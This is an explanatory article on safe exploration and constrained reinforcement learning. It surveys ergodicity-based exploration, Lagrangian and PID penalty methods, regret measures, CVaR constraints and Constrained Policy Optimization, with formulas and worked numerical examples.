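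They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down steep slopes but could only climb gentle ones. After 15,000 steps, the uncertainty about the terrain had fallen by these amounts, measured as entropy:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

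A safety requirement led to more exploration because the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A requirement based on the averaged model did as badly as having no requirement. In the table, the rover also learned nearly five times as much with a 70% safety requirement as with a 98% one, but 70% would be too risky for a real Mars mission.

Pecka and Svoboda objected in 2014 that ergodicity is irrelevant to many practical problems, and Ray and colleagues repeat the objection. A rule against irreversible actions forbids good ones as well as bad ones. A robot that welds two parts or cuts cloth, for example, can't return to its starting state. The criterion also permits some harm, since a robot can run somebody over and still drive back to its starting point. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework does allow other requirements, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe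 set. According to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), later researchers developed exploration strategies that satisfy constraints instead of ensuring recovery. Some of these strategies kept the idea of a way back, including the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), whose agent learns a statistical model of which states are safe.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) drops the assumption of ergodicity altogether and presents negative results for agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It proposes leaving exploration to a mentor, much as the helicopter researchers had done.

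### Sorting the methods in 2015

By this time there were dozens of methods and no agreed way to organise them. García and Fernández divided them according to whether they changed what the agent optimises or how it explores:

| What changes | Approach | Basic idea |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Worst case | Maximise the lowest possible return |
| Objective | Risk-sensitive | Combine return and risk in one score |
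| Objective | Constrained | Maximise return within limits |
| Objective | Other criteria | Borrow risk measures from finance |
| Exploration | External knowledge | Use prior knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher |
| Exploration | Risk-directed | Let a measure of risk influence which actions to try |

The division isn't clean, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently, as García and Fernández acknowledge.

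Constraints account for only four of the 38 entries in the survey's overview, and two of those are versions of the ergodicity work. The survey puts Geibel and Wysotzki under risk-sensitive methods because their algorithm uses a weighted sum, even though they had stated their problem as a constrained one. The constraints it does discuss mostly set a minimum return or a maximum variance, with no separate cost signal. García and Fernández thought the threshold was hard to choose, and that such methods didn't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. New York State's tax department was already using a constrained method to optimise collections within legal and staffing limits. Four years after the survey, Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard for the whole field.

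### A problem in AI safety

Amodei and colleagues brought safe exploration to a new audience with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They listed it alongside problems such as supervising systems whose work is impractical to check in full and handling situations unlike those in training. They called safe exploration arguably the most studied problem on their list.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that safe exploration needed more research because the hard-coded rules engineers usually rely on were unlikely to be enough for more complex agents. A robot helicopter can have a routine that overrides its policy and gains altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. The paper also warned that better exploration could be more dangerous, because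 an agent that follows a coherent bad plan for a long time may do more damage than one that occasionally acts at random. But a little knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

A later critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), questions how much of the problem is technical. It examines two accidents involving self-driving vehicles and attributes them mainly to people's failure to engage with the safety features, not to how those features worked. In one case, American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", which a better exploration algorithm would not have fixed.

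Amodei and colleagues described six directions for research: risk-sensitive objectives, demonstrations, practice in simulators, exploration within a region known to be safe, exploration that a trusted policy could recover from, and human approval of risky actions. Constraints appear only under the safe-region approach, in a sentence about work that keeps safety and performance in separate functions. Researchers had tried few of these ideas with modern neural networks. The risk-sensitive methods, for example, were untested with them, though Amodei and colleagues expected that some could be adapted.

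They also asked for a shared set of test environments. Helicopter competitions and Mars simulations already existed, but an agent could learn the quirks of one such test without learning to avoid danger in general. They wanted many different pitfalls, both physical and abstract, that would catch a careless agent but follow enough of a pattern for a clever one to predict. The eventual goal was a single agent design that could learn to avoid the catastrophes in all the environments.

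## How do Lagrangian methods enforce a constraint?

A Lagrangian method turns the cost limit into a penalty and adjusts that penalty while the agent learns. Beutler and Ross did something similar in 1985, but they knew the transition probabilities and could solve the problem again for every penalty they tried. An agent that learns from experience instead alternates between small changes to its policy and small changes to the penalty. The method requires only minor changes to an ordinary reinforcement learning program, which helps explain why so many researchers use it with neural networks.

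### From a limit to a price

The *Lagrangian* combines return and cost in one score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost. Now consider the problem

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

It works like a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks the $\lambda$ that makes the score as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower the score without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which makes the score $J(\pi)$. The agent therefore does best by choosing the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$ among those within the limit, which is also the solution to the constrained problem.

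Learning algorithms mostly work in the opposite order. For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. The score of that policy is the *dual function*, $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. It is never below the best feasible return, because the best feasible policy alone already scores at least that much. The algorithm therefore looks for the $\lambda$ with the lowest $D$. At each $\lambda$, the slope of $D$ is $d - J_C$ for the best policy there, so going downhill means raising the penalty when the cost is too high and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. This gives a loop of three steps:

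1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy on $r - \lambda c$.
3. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$, where $\hat J_C$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ is a step size.

The maximum in step 3 stops $\lambda$ from going negative, because a negative value would reward the agent for causing harm. Methods of this kind are also called primal-dual methods, with the policy as the primal variable and $\lambda$ as the dual variable.

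Updating $\lambda$ in small steps matters because the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$ for a fixed policy, so an exact minimum would always be at zero or at the largest permitted penalty. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response and propose a different objective for the multiplier that avoids it but requires a short numerical search.

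### The two routes again

In the earlier example, the fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, the slow route has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the limit is 1. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.2, and the robot always takes the best route for the current penalty, choosing the slow one if the two tie.

| Episode | $\lambda$ | Route | Cost | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
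| 1 | 0 | Fast | 5 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Fast | 5 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | Slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | Slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Slow (tie) | 0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | Fast | 5 | +0.8 |
| 7 | 1.8 | Slow | 0 | −0.2 |

The penalty gradually falls from 1.8 back to 1.0, the robot goes fast once, and the cycle repeats, so one episode in five is fast. The average cost is exactly 1 and the average reward is 5.2, the same as for the best feasible policy.

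But the robot never uses that policy. It alternates between one that always goes fast, at five times the permitted cost, and one that always goes slow. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the final policy has a one-in-five chance of being the fast one. A smaller step doesn't help much. With $\eta = 0.02$, the penalty stays between 1.18 and 1.26 once it has settled, but the robot still switches between the same two policies, and it begins with 15 fast episodes in a row instead of two.

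### The duality gap

Here the dual function is $10 - 4\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 1.2$ and $4 + \lambda$ after that. Its lowest value is 5.2, which equals the best feasible return, so the difference between them, called the *duality gap*, is zero. If the robot could use only deterministic policies, the best feasible return would fall to 4 while the dual function stayed the same, so the gap would be 1.2.

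Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for discounted problems in general. They assumed that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, which is known as *Slater's condition*. The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different cost limits. The result is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose return and cost are the averages of the other two policies' returns and costs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit. By a standard theorem, this concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the gap is zero.

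Paternain and colleagues also covered policies defined by a fixed number of weights, such as neural networks. If the network can imitate any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the shortfall is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the imitation error may be multiplied by a hundred. They acknowledge that the usual networks don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. In a given state, such a policy can't mix hard left and hard right turns without also going straight ahead some of the time.

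In their own test, an agent crossed a grid by either of two bridges and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each penalty, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per update. The gap grew when they made the agent treat larger blocks of squares as one state, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

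The result has limits even in theory. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a nonzero gap, where the constraint has to hold for a range of possible transition probabilities. It finds that the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value. A zero gap guarantees the right penalty but not necessarily the right policy, since every mixture of the two routes ties at $\lambda = 1.2$.

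### Updating the penalty slowly

Vivek Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm for constrained problems in 2005. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy, and the critic learns to estimate returns, which makes the policy's updates less noisy. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor list Borkar's algorithm among the main Lagrangian approaches and present their own, RCPO, for neural networks.

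RCPO updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the penalty slowest. The penalty therefore stays almost constant while the policy nearly finishes adapting to it. The convergence proof requires the ratio of the penalty's step size to the policy's to shrink to zero, for example with step sizes of $1/k$ for the penalty and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the policy at update $k$. The proof also assumes, roughly, that an agent that keeps reducing its cost will always end up within the limit. It guarantees a feasible policy, but not necessarily the best one.

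A critic needs a quantity that adds up step by step, and some constraints don't, such as a limit on a motor's average torque over an episode. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the policy and critic on a discounted version of the penalty, but update $\lambda$ using the real constraint. They tested this on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25%. Three of them show how much the outcome depends on the robot:

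| Robot | No penalty: torque, reward | Fixed $\lambda = 0.1$ | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

The same fixed penalty was too weak for the swimmer and left the half-cheetah barely moving, which supports the case for adjusting the penalty automatically. But RCPO ended slightly above the limit on three of the six robots. On the walker, it earned less than a fifth of the reward earned by the agent without any penalty, which was already within the limit.

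### Treating the penalty as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that when updates are slow, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. They also saw costs overshoot the limit or oscillate around it in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

They explain the swings with control theory. Step 3 of the loop adds up past violations, which engineers call *integral control*. The penalty keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. By then the penalty is too high, and the cost continues to fall. The penalty's swings therefore lag a quarter of a cycle behind the cost's.

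The two routes give a simple version of their equations. Suppose that the probability $p$ of going fast now changes gradually, at a rate of $6 - 5\lambda$, which is the slope of the Lagrangian, and that $\lambda$ changes at a rate of $\alpha(5p - 1)$. Combining the two gives

$$\ddot p + 25\alpha\,(p - 0.2) = 0,$$

the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. It swings around 0.2 forever. If we also add to $\lambda$ a term proportional to the current violation, with strength $\beta$, the equation becomes

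$$\ddot p + 25\beta\,\dot p + 25\alpha\,(p - 0.2) = 0 .$$

The new middle term damps the swings, as friction would, until $p$ settles at 0.2. This works only because $p$ changes gradually. If the robot jumped straight to the best route for each penalty, as in the table, no rule for $\lambda$ could make $p$ settle.

The full method is a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering, with proportional, integral and derivative terms:

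$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$ (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds the limit. If the limit is 25 and the cost rises from 10 to 20, the term adds $10K_D$ to the penalty. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, because a large penalty would otherwise cause a destabilising change in the policy.

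They added the controller to *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy, and tested it in four Safety Gym environments, with robots ranging from a point-like one to a four-legged one with 12 joints. They measured safety by adding up the violations over all of training, with no credit for iterations below the limit. The proportional term reduced this total in all four environments for every $K_I$ below about 0.1. A large $K_I$ on its own also stopped the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the example they show. Each result is an average of only four runs, and they chose the controller settings by hand.

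Other researchers have had less success. *Sauté RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied $K_D$ on a task where a simulated car pushes an object. The violation rate was 51% with $K_D = 1$ and 99.8% with $K_D = 0.001$, and on a second task it was above 99% at every setting tested. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs reasonably steady. All three papers promote competing methods, so there was little incentive to make the PID controller look good, but they agree that it needs careful tuning.

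*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) gives a better explanation of why the proportional term helps. The *augmented Lagrangian* method, which dates from 1969, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, and Stooke and colleagues had noticed that this produces similar friction. The paper shows that using the proportional and integral terms with single gradient steps is equivalent to this older method. Decades of theory about the older method may therefore apply to the newer one, at least in that setting.

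### Do safe episodes make up for unsafe ones?

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the total amount by which it falls short over $K$ episodes. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall goes to zero. For a constraint there are two ways to count it:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

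In weak regret, episodes below the limit offset earlier violations. The robot's five-episode cycle has one violation of 4 and four episodes that are 1 below the limit, so over 1,000 episodes its weak regret is 0 and its strong regret is 800. Driving very carefully the next day does not make up for a crash, and Müller, Alatur and colleagues make this point with a similar example in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). Efroni and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that all the known guarantees for Lagrangian methods were for weak regret. Methods based on linear programming had guarantees for strong regret, but these methods are much harder to use on large problems.

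*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presented an algorithm based on the augmented Lagrangian that avoids the cancellation but requires a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues then found a method that requires less. They give the agent a bonus equal to $\tau$ times the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and shrink the penalty slightly at each update.

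The bonus makes the best policy change smoothly with the penalty. For the two routes, the best probability of going fast becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6-5\lambda)/\tau}} .$$

With $\tau = 1$ and the old step size of 0.2, $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 0.80 to 1.48 and stays there, with $p = 0.2$. This calculation leaves out the shrinking of the penalty, which would shift the result a little. At this step size, a bonus with $\tau$ below 0.4 brings the oscillation back, while one that is too large generally makes the policy more random than it should be.

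Müller and colleagues proved that the strong regret of their algorithm grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. This was the first such result for an efficient primal-dual method, but the bound is weak. Under this bound, halving the average violation could take roughly 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under the $\sqrt{K}$ bound that the linear programming methods achieve. In simulations on a random problem with five states, the algorithm did much better than its bound. The ordinary method kept violating the constraint indefinitely, and changing its learning rate altered the speed of the oscillations but not their size.

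A related problem is which policy to use after training. Many convergence proofs apply only to a *mixture policy*, which means storing every policy from training and picking one at random. The robot could still end up with the reckless one. Ding and Zhang (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved that the policies themselves converge if the algorithm uses an entropy bonus or a form of update that anticipates the next gradient. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, proved faster convergence. Cutting the error to a tenth requires about 3,200 times as many policy updates under their bound, compared with 10 billion times as many under the earlier bound of Müller and colleagues, which covers episodes of fixed length. Lu and Lin's guarantees cover tables and policies built on fixed features,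 but not deep networks.

### Limits on the worst episodes

Even strong regret counts only expected cost, so a robot that goes fast at random 20% of the time has none at all.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, adapted the Lagrangian to chance constraints and to conditional value at risk, the average over the worst episodes. The second of these looks hard to optimise, because which episodes are the worst depends on the policy. A formula from finance gets around this. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes that count as the worst, then

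$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - z)\big] \Big\} .$$

The algorithm replaces $J_C$ with this expression and adjusts the threshold $z$ along with the policy and the penalty. For a robot that goes fast 2% of the time, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the minimum is at $z = 0$ and equals $0.02 \times 5 / 0.1 = 1$, exactly the limit. Episodes with a cost below $z$ contribute nothing to the expectation, so the agent learns about its risk from only a small part of its data.

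*Sauté RL* compared such a method with others on a simulated car:

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with conditional value at risk | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

Limiting the worst episodes cut the mean cost by more than 90% and lowered the task score by about 7%, but one episode in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more. Sauté, which did best on cost, adds the remaining cost allowance to the state. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) also limited the worst runs, combining PPO with a minimum on their average return for a four-legged robot.

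A single penalty can't enforce a separate limit in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces it with a neural network that outputs a penalty for each state. Training two networks against each other is unstable, so the method adds the augmented Lagrangian's squared penalty to dampen the fluctuations.

Borkar has since studied safety requirements other than limits on expected cost. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) aim to keep the system out of unsafe states at every step by splitting the controller in two. An emergency part maximises the long-run chance of staying within a set of safe states under the worst-case behaviour of the regular part, and the regular part then minimises the average running cost. The designer specifies which states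 are safe, but the agent must learn from experience which actions keep it in those states.

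## How does Constrained Policy Optimization work?

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to keep the agent within its cost limit at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method typically meets the limit only once training has converged. CPO considers the policies close to the current one and, among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, picks the one with the highest estimated return. The hard part is estimating the cost of a policy that the agent has never run.

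### The gap in 2017

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues knew of no method that worked with neural networks and kept every policy within its limits during training. The Lagrangian method of Chow and colleagues guaranteed this only for the policy it converged to.

Ten years earlier, Uchibe and Doya's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* had used *gradient projection*, which removes the part of the policy gradient that would raise the cost when a policy is at its cost limit. Achiam and colleagues object that this can't prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. The method leaves the gradient unchanged while the policy is below the limit, so a single large step can exceed the limit. Bou Ammar and colleagues proposed a method with safety constraints in 2015, but it assumed that the constraints were linear in the policy's parameters, and each update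 required a calculation too slow for deep networks.

Ideally, each update would solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $D$ measures how far the new policy is from it. The agent only has data from $\pi_k$, so it doesn't know $J_C(\pi)$ for any other policy. It could run each candidate and measure the cost, but some of the candidates would be unsafe.

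### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

CPO's estimates use *advantages*. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return of letting the policy choose as usual:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}$ uses costs in place of rewards. If braking leads to an expected future cost of 2 in a state where the policy's average is 3, braking has a cost advantage of −1.

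Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that advantages under an old policy $\pi$ give the exact return of a new policy $\pi'$. The same identity holds for cost:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits counting for less. It is the occupancy measure from the linear programme, summed over actions and scaled to add up to 1. The agent doesn't know this distribution either, but it has plenty of states from $d^{\pi}$, the distribution under the old policy. Replacing $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$ gives an approximation called the *surrogate*, which the agent can calculate for any candidate policy by reweighting the actions it has already tried.

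A small example shows how this replacement goes wrong. A robot drives down a corridor and turns into a side room with probability 0.1. Once inside, it speeds with probability 0.1, which has a cost of 10. Without discounting, its expected cost is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.1$.

Suppose a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2. The true cost is 0.4, but the surrogate gives 0.3. It adds 0.1 for the extra visits to the room at the old rate of speeding and 0.1 for the extra speeding at the old rate of visits, but leaves out the extra speeding on the extra visits. If both probabilities rise only to 0.11, the true cost is 0.121 and the surrogate gives 0.12. The change is ten times smaller and the error is a hundred times smaller, so the surrogate is reliable for small changes.

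### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, had already used surrogates to train agents for reward alone. Their method, TRPO, measures the difference between two policies in a state by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} .$$

The divergence is zero if the old and new policies are identical, and about 0.02 if the old one turns left half the time and the new one 60% of the time.

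Schulman and colleagues proved that the true return falls below the surrogate by at most a constant times the KL divergence in the state where the two policies differ most. An agent that maximises the surrogate minus this penalty therefore never gets worse, provided that its advantages are exact. But the constant is $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is nearly 40,000 times $\epsilon$, so the policy would hardly change at each update. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, called the trust region. A separate limit for every state was impractical, so they limited the average divergence over the states that the agent visits. They described this as a heuristic, but in their experiments it worked about as well as limiting the divergence in the worst state.

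Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that uses the average directly. For a cost, it is

$$J_C(\pi') \le J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

The first two terms on the right are the surrogate, and the last is the most that the surrogate can underestimate the cost. *Total variation*, $D_{TV}$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities, so it is 0.1 when the probability of turning left goes from 50% to 60%. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions.

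The first step of the proof shows that the surrogate's error comes entirely from using the wrong distribution of states, so it is at most $\epsilon_C$ times the difference between $d^{\pi'}$ and $d^{\pi}$, divided by $1-\gamma$. The second step bounds that difference by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation. The combined bound has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator because costs add up over the whole run and a different action early on can change where the agent is for the rest of it. Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time.

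Under Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so an average KL divergence of 0.01 keeps the average total variation to at most about 0.07. The corresponding lower bound for reward also explains why using the average KL divergence had worked for TRPO.

An update that subtracted the worst-case error from the estimated reward and added it to the estimated cost would never lower the return or break the limit, if the first policy was feasible and all the estimates were exact. However, its steps would be tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, a policy whose cost was 10 below the limit could move only about 0.00005 in KL divergence if its estimated cost stayed the same. CPO therefore drops the error terms and relies on a trust region, as TRPO does:

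$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \\
& \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta .
\end{aligned}
$$

The bar means an average over the states that the current policy visits. If there are several costs, each has its own constraint of the same form.

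### From the formula to an algorithm

Solving this problem exactly is too slow for a neural network, so CPO solves an approximation. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights. For small changes, the surrogates for reward and cost are almost linear in $x$, with gradients $g$ and $b$. The KL divergence has no linear part, because both it and its gradient are zero when $x = 0$. Its first approximation is quadratic, with a matrix $H$ that describes how strongly the weights affect the agent's behaviour. Writing $e = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, negative if there is room to spare, the problem becomes

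$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^{\top}Hx \le \delta .$$

The number of unknowns is still the number of weights. The dual problem has only one unknown for each constraint, namely a multiplier $\lambda$ for the cost and a multiplier $\mu$ for the trust region. (Achiam and colleagues write these as $\nu$ and $\lambda$.) Once they are known, the step is

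$$x = \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

With a single cost there is even a formula for the multipliers. Let $q = g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, $r = g^{\top}H^{-1}b$ and $s = b^{\top}H^{-1}b$. If the cost limit affects the step, then

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - e^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \mu e}{s}.$$

If it doesn't, $\lambda = 0$ and CPO takes the same step as TRPO.

The vector $g - \lambda b$ is the gradient of reward minus a penalty on cost, so CPO's step has the same form as a Lagrangian method's. But CPO calculates $\lambda$ afresh at every update from the current cost and gradients instead of adjusting the previous value, and therefore needs no learning rate for the penalty.

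The whole update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. Estimate its cost and the advantages for reward and cost, with the help of neural networks that predict future rewards and costs.
2. Calculate $g$, $b$ and $e$ from the batch.
3. If some step within the trust region satisfies the linear cost constraint, find the best one. Otherwise, calculate a recovery step that only reduces the cost.
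4. Try the proposed step on the original surrogates and the sampled KL divergence. If it violates a constraint there, shorten it and try again.

Inverting $H$ would be too expensive. The policy network for the simulated humanoid in the CPO experiments has about 9,000 weights, so $H$ has about 81 million entries. The *conjugate gradient method* avoids this by finding $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ through repeated multiplications of $H$ by a vector, without ever storing the matrix. TRPO uses it too, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives TRPO's first trial step as

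$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{v^{\top}Hv}}\;v, \qquad v = H^{-1}g ,$$

which goes right to the edge of the approximate trust region.

Step 4, a *backtracking line search*, is necessary because the approximations may be wrong even when the step is fairly small. Because the search reuses the batch, the agent doesn't have to try the new policy in the environment first, but the search also can't correct errors in the batch.

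### A step with two parameters

Suppose a policy has only two parameters and $H$ is the identity matrix, so both parameters affect behaviour equally. The reward gradient is $g = (1,1)$, so raising either parameter increases the reward. The cost gradient is $b = (1,0)$, so only the first parameter affects the cost. With $\delta = 0.005$, the longest permitted step has length 0.1.

Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.071, 0.071)$, directly along $g$. It would raise the cost by 0.071. If the current policy has only 0.05 of room, this is too much. Here $q = 2$, $r = 1$, $s = 1$ and $e = -0.05$, which gives $\mu = 11.55$ and $\lambda = 0.42$. The step is

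$$x = \frac{1}{11.55}\,(1 - 0.42,\; 1) = (0.05,\; 0.087).$$

The first parameter moves only as far as the limit permits, and the second moves until the step reaches the edge of the trust region. The predicted gain in reward is 0.137, compared with 0.141 for the unconstrained step. Shortening the unconstrained step to $(0.05, 0.05)$ would also satisfy the limit, but the gain would be only 0.1.

The step changes with the current cost:

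| Current cost | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below limit | 0 | (0.071, 0.071) | +0.141 | 0.129 below |
| 0.05 below limit | 0.42 | (0.05, 0.087) | +0.137 | At limit |
| At limit | 1 | (0, 0.1) | +0.1 | At limit |
| 0.05 above limit | 1.58 | (−0.05, 0.087) | +0.037 | At limit |
| 0.2 above limit | None (recovery) | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.1 above |

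Gradient projection would give the same direction as CPO if the policy were already at the constraint limit. But with the policy 0.05 below the limit, gradient projection would not apply the constraint and could take the full unconstrained step, which would put the policy 0.021 over the limit.

In the fourth row, CPO corrects a small violation and still improves the reward. In the last, no step of length 0.1 can bring the cost back within the limit, so CPO uses the recovery step

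$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b ,$$

which lowers the predicted cost as fast as the trust region permits and disregards the reward. In this example it would take two such steps to get back to the limit. Achiam and colleagues included recovery because errors in the estimates can put even a careful agent over the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, a later alternative, cites this infeasibility as a reason for dividing the update into two stages.

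### What "near-constraint satisfaction" means

Dropping the error terms has a price, and the paper's second proposition states it. If the update with the trust region has a solution, the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The last term is the largest possible excess over the limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it is about 140. But if the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, even for an agent that is unsafe at every step, so in this case the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy.

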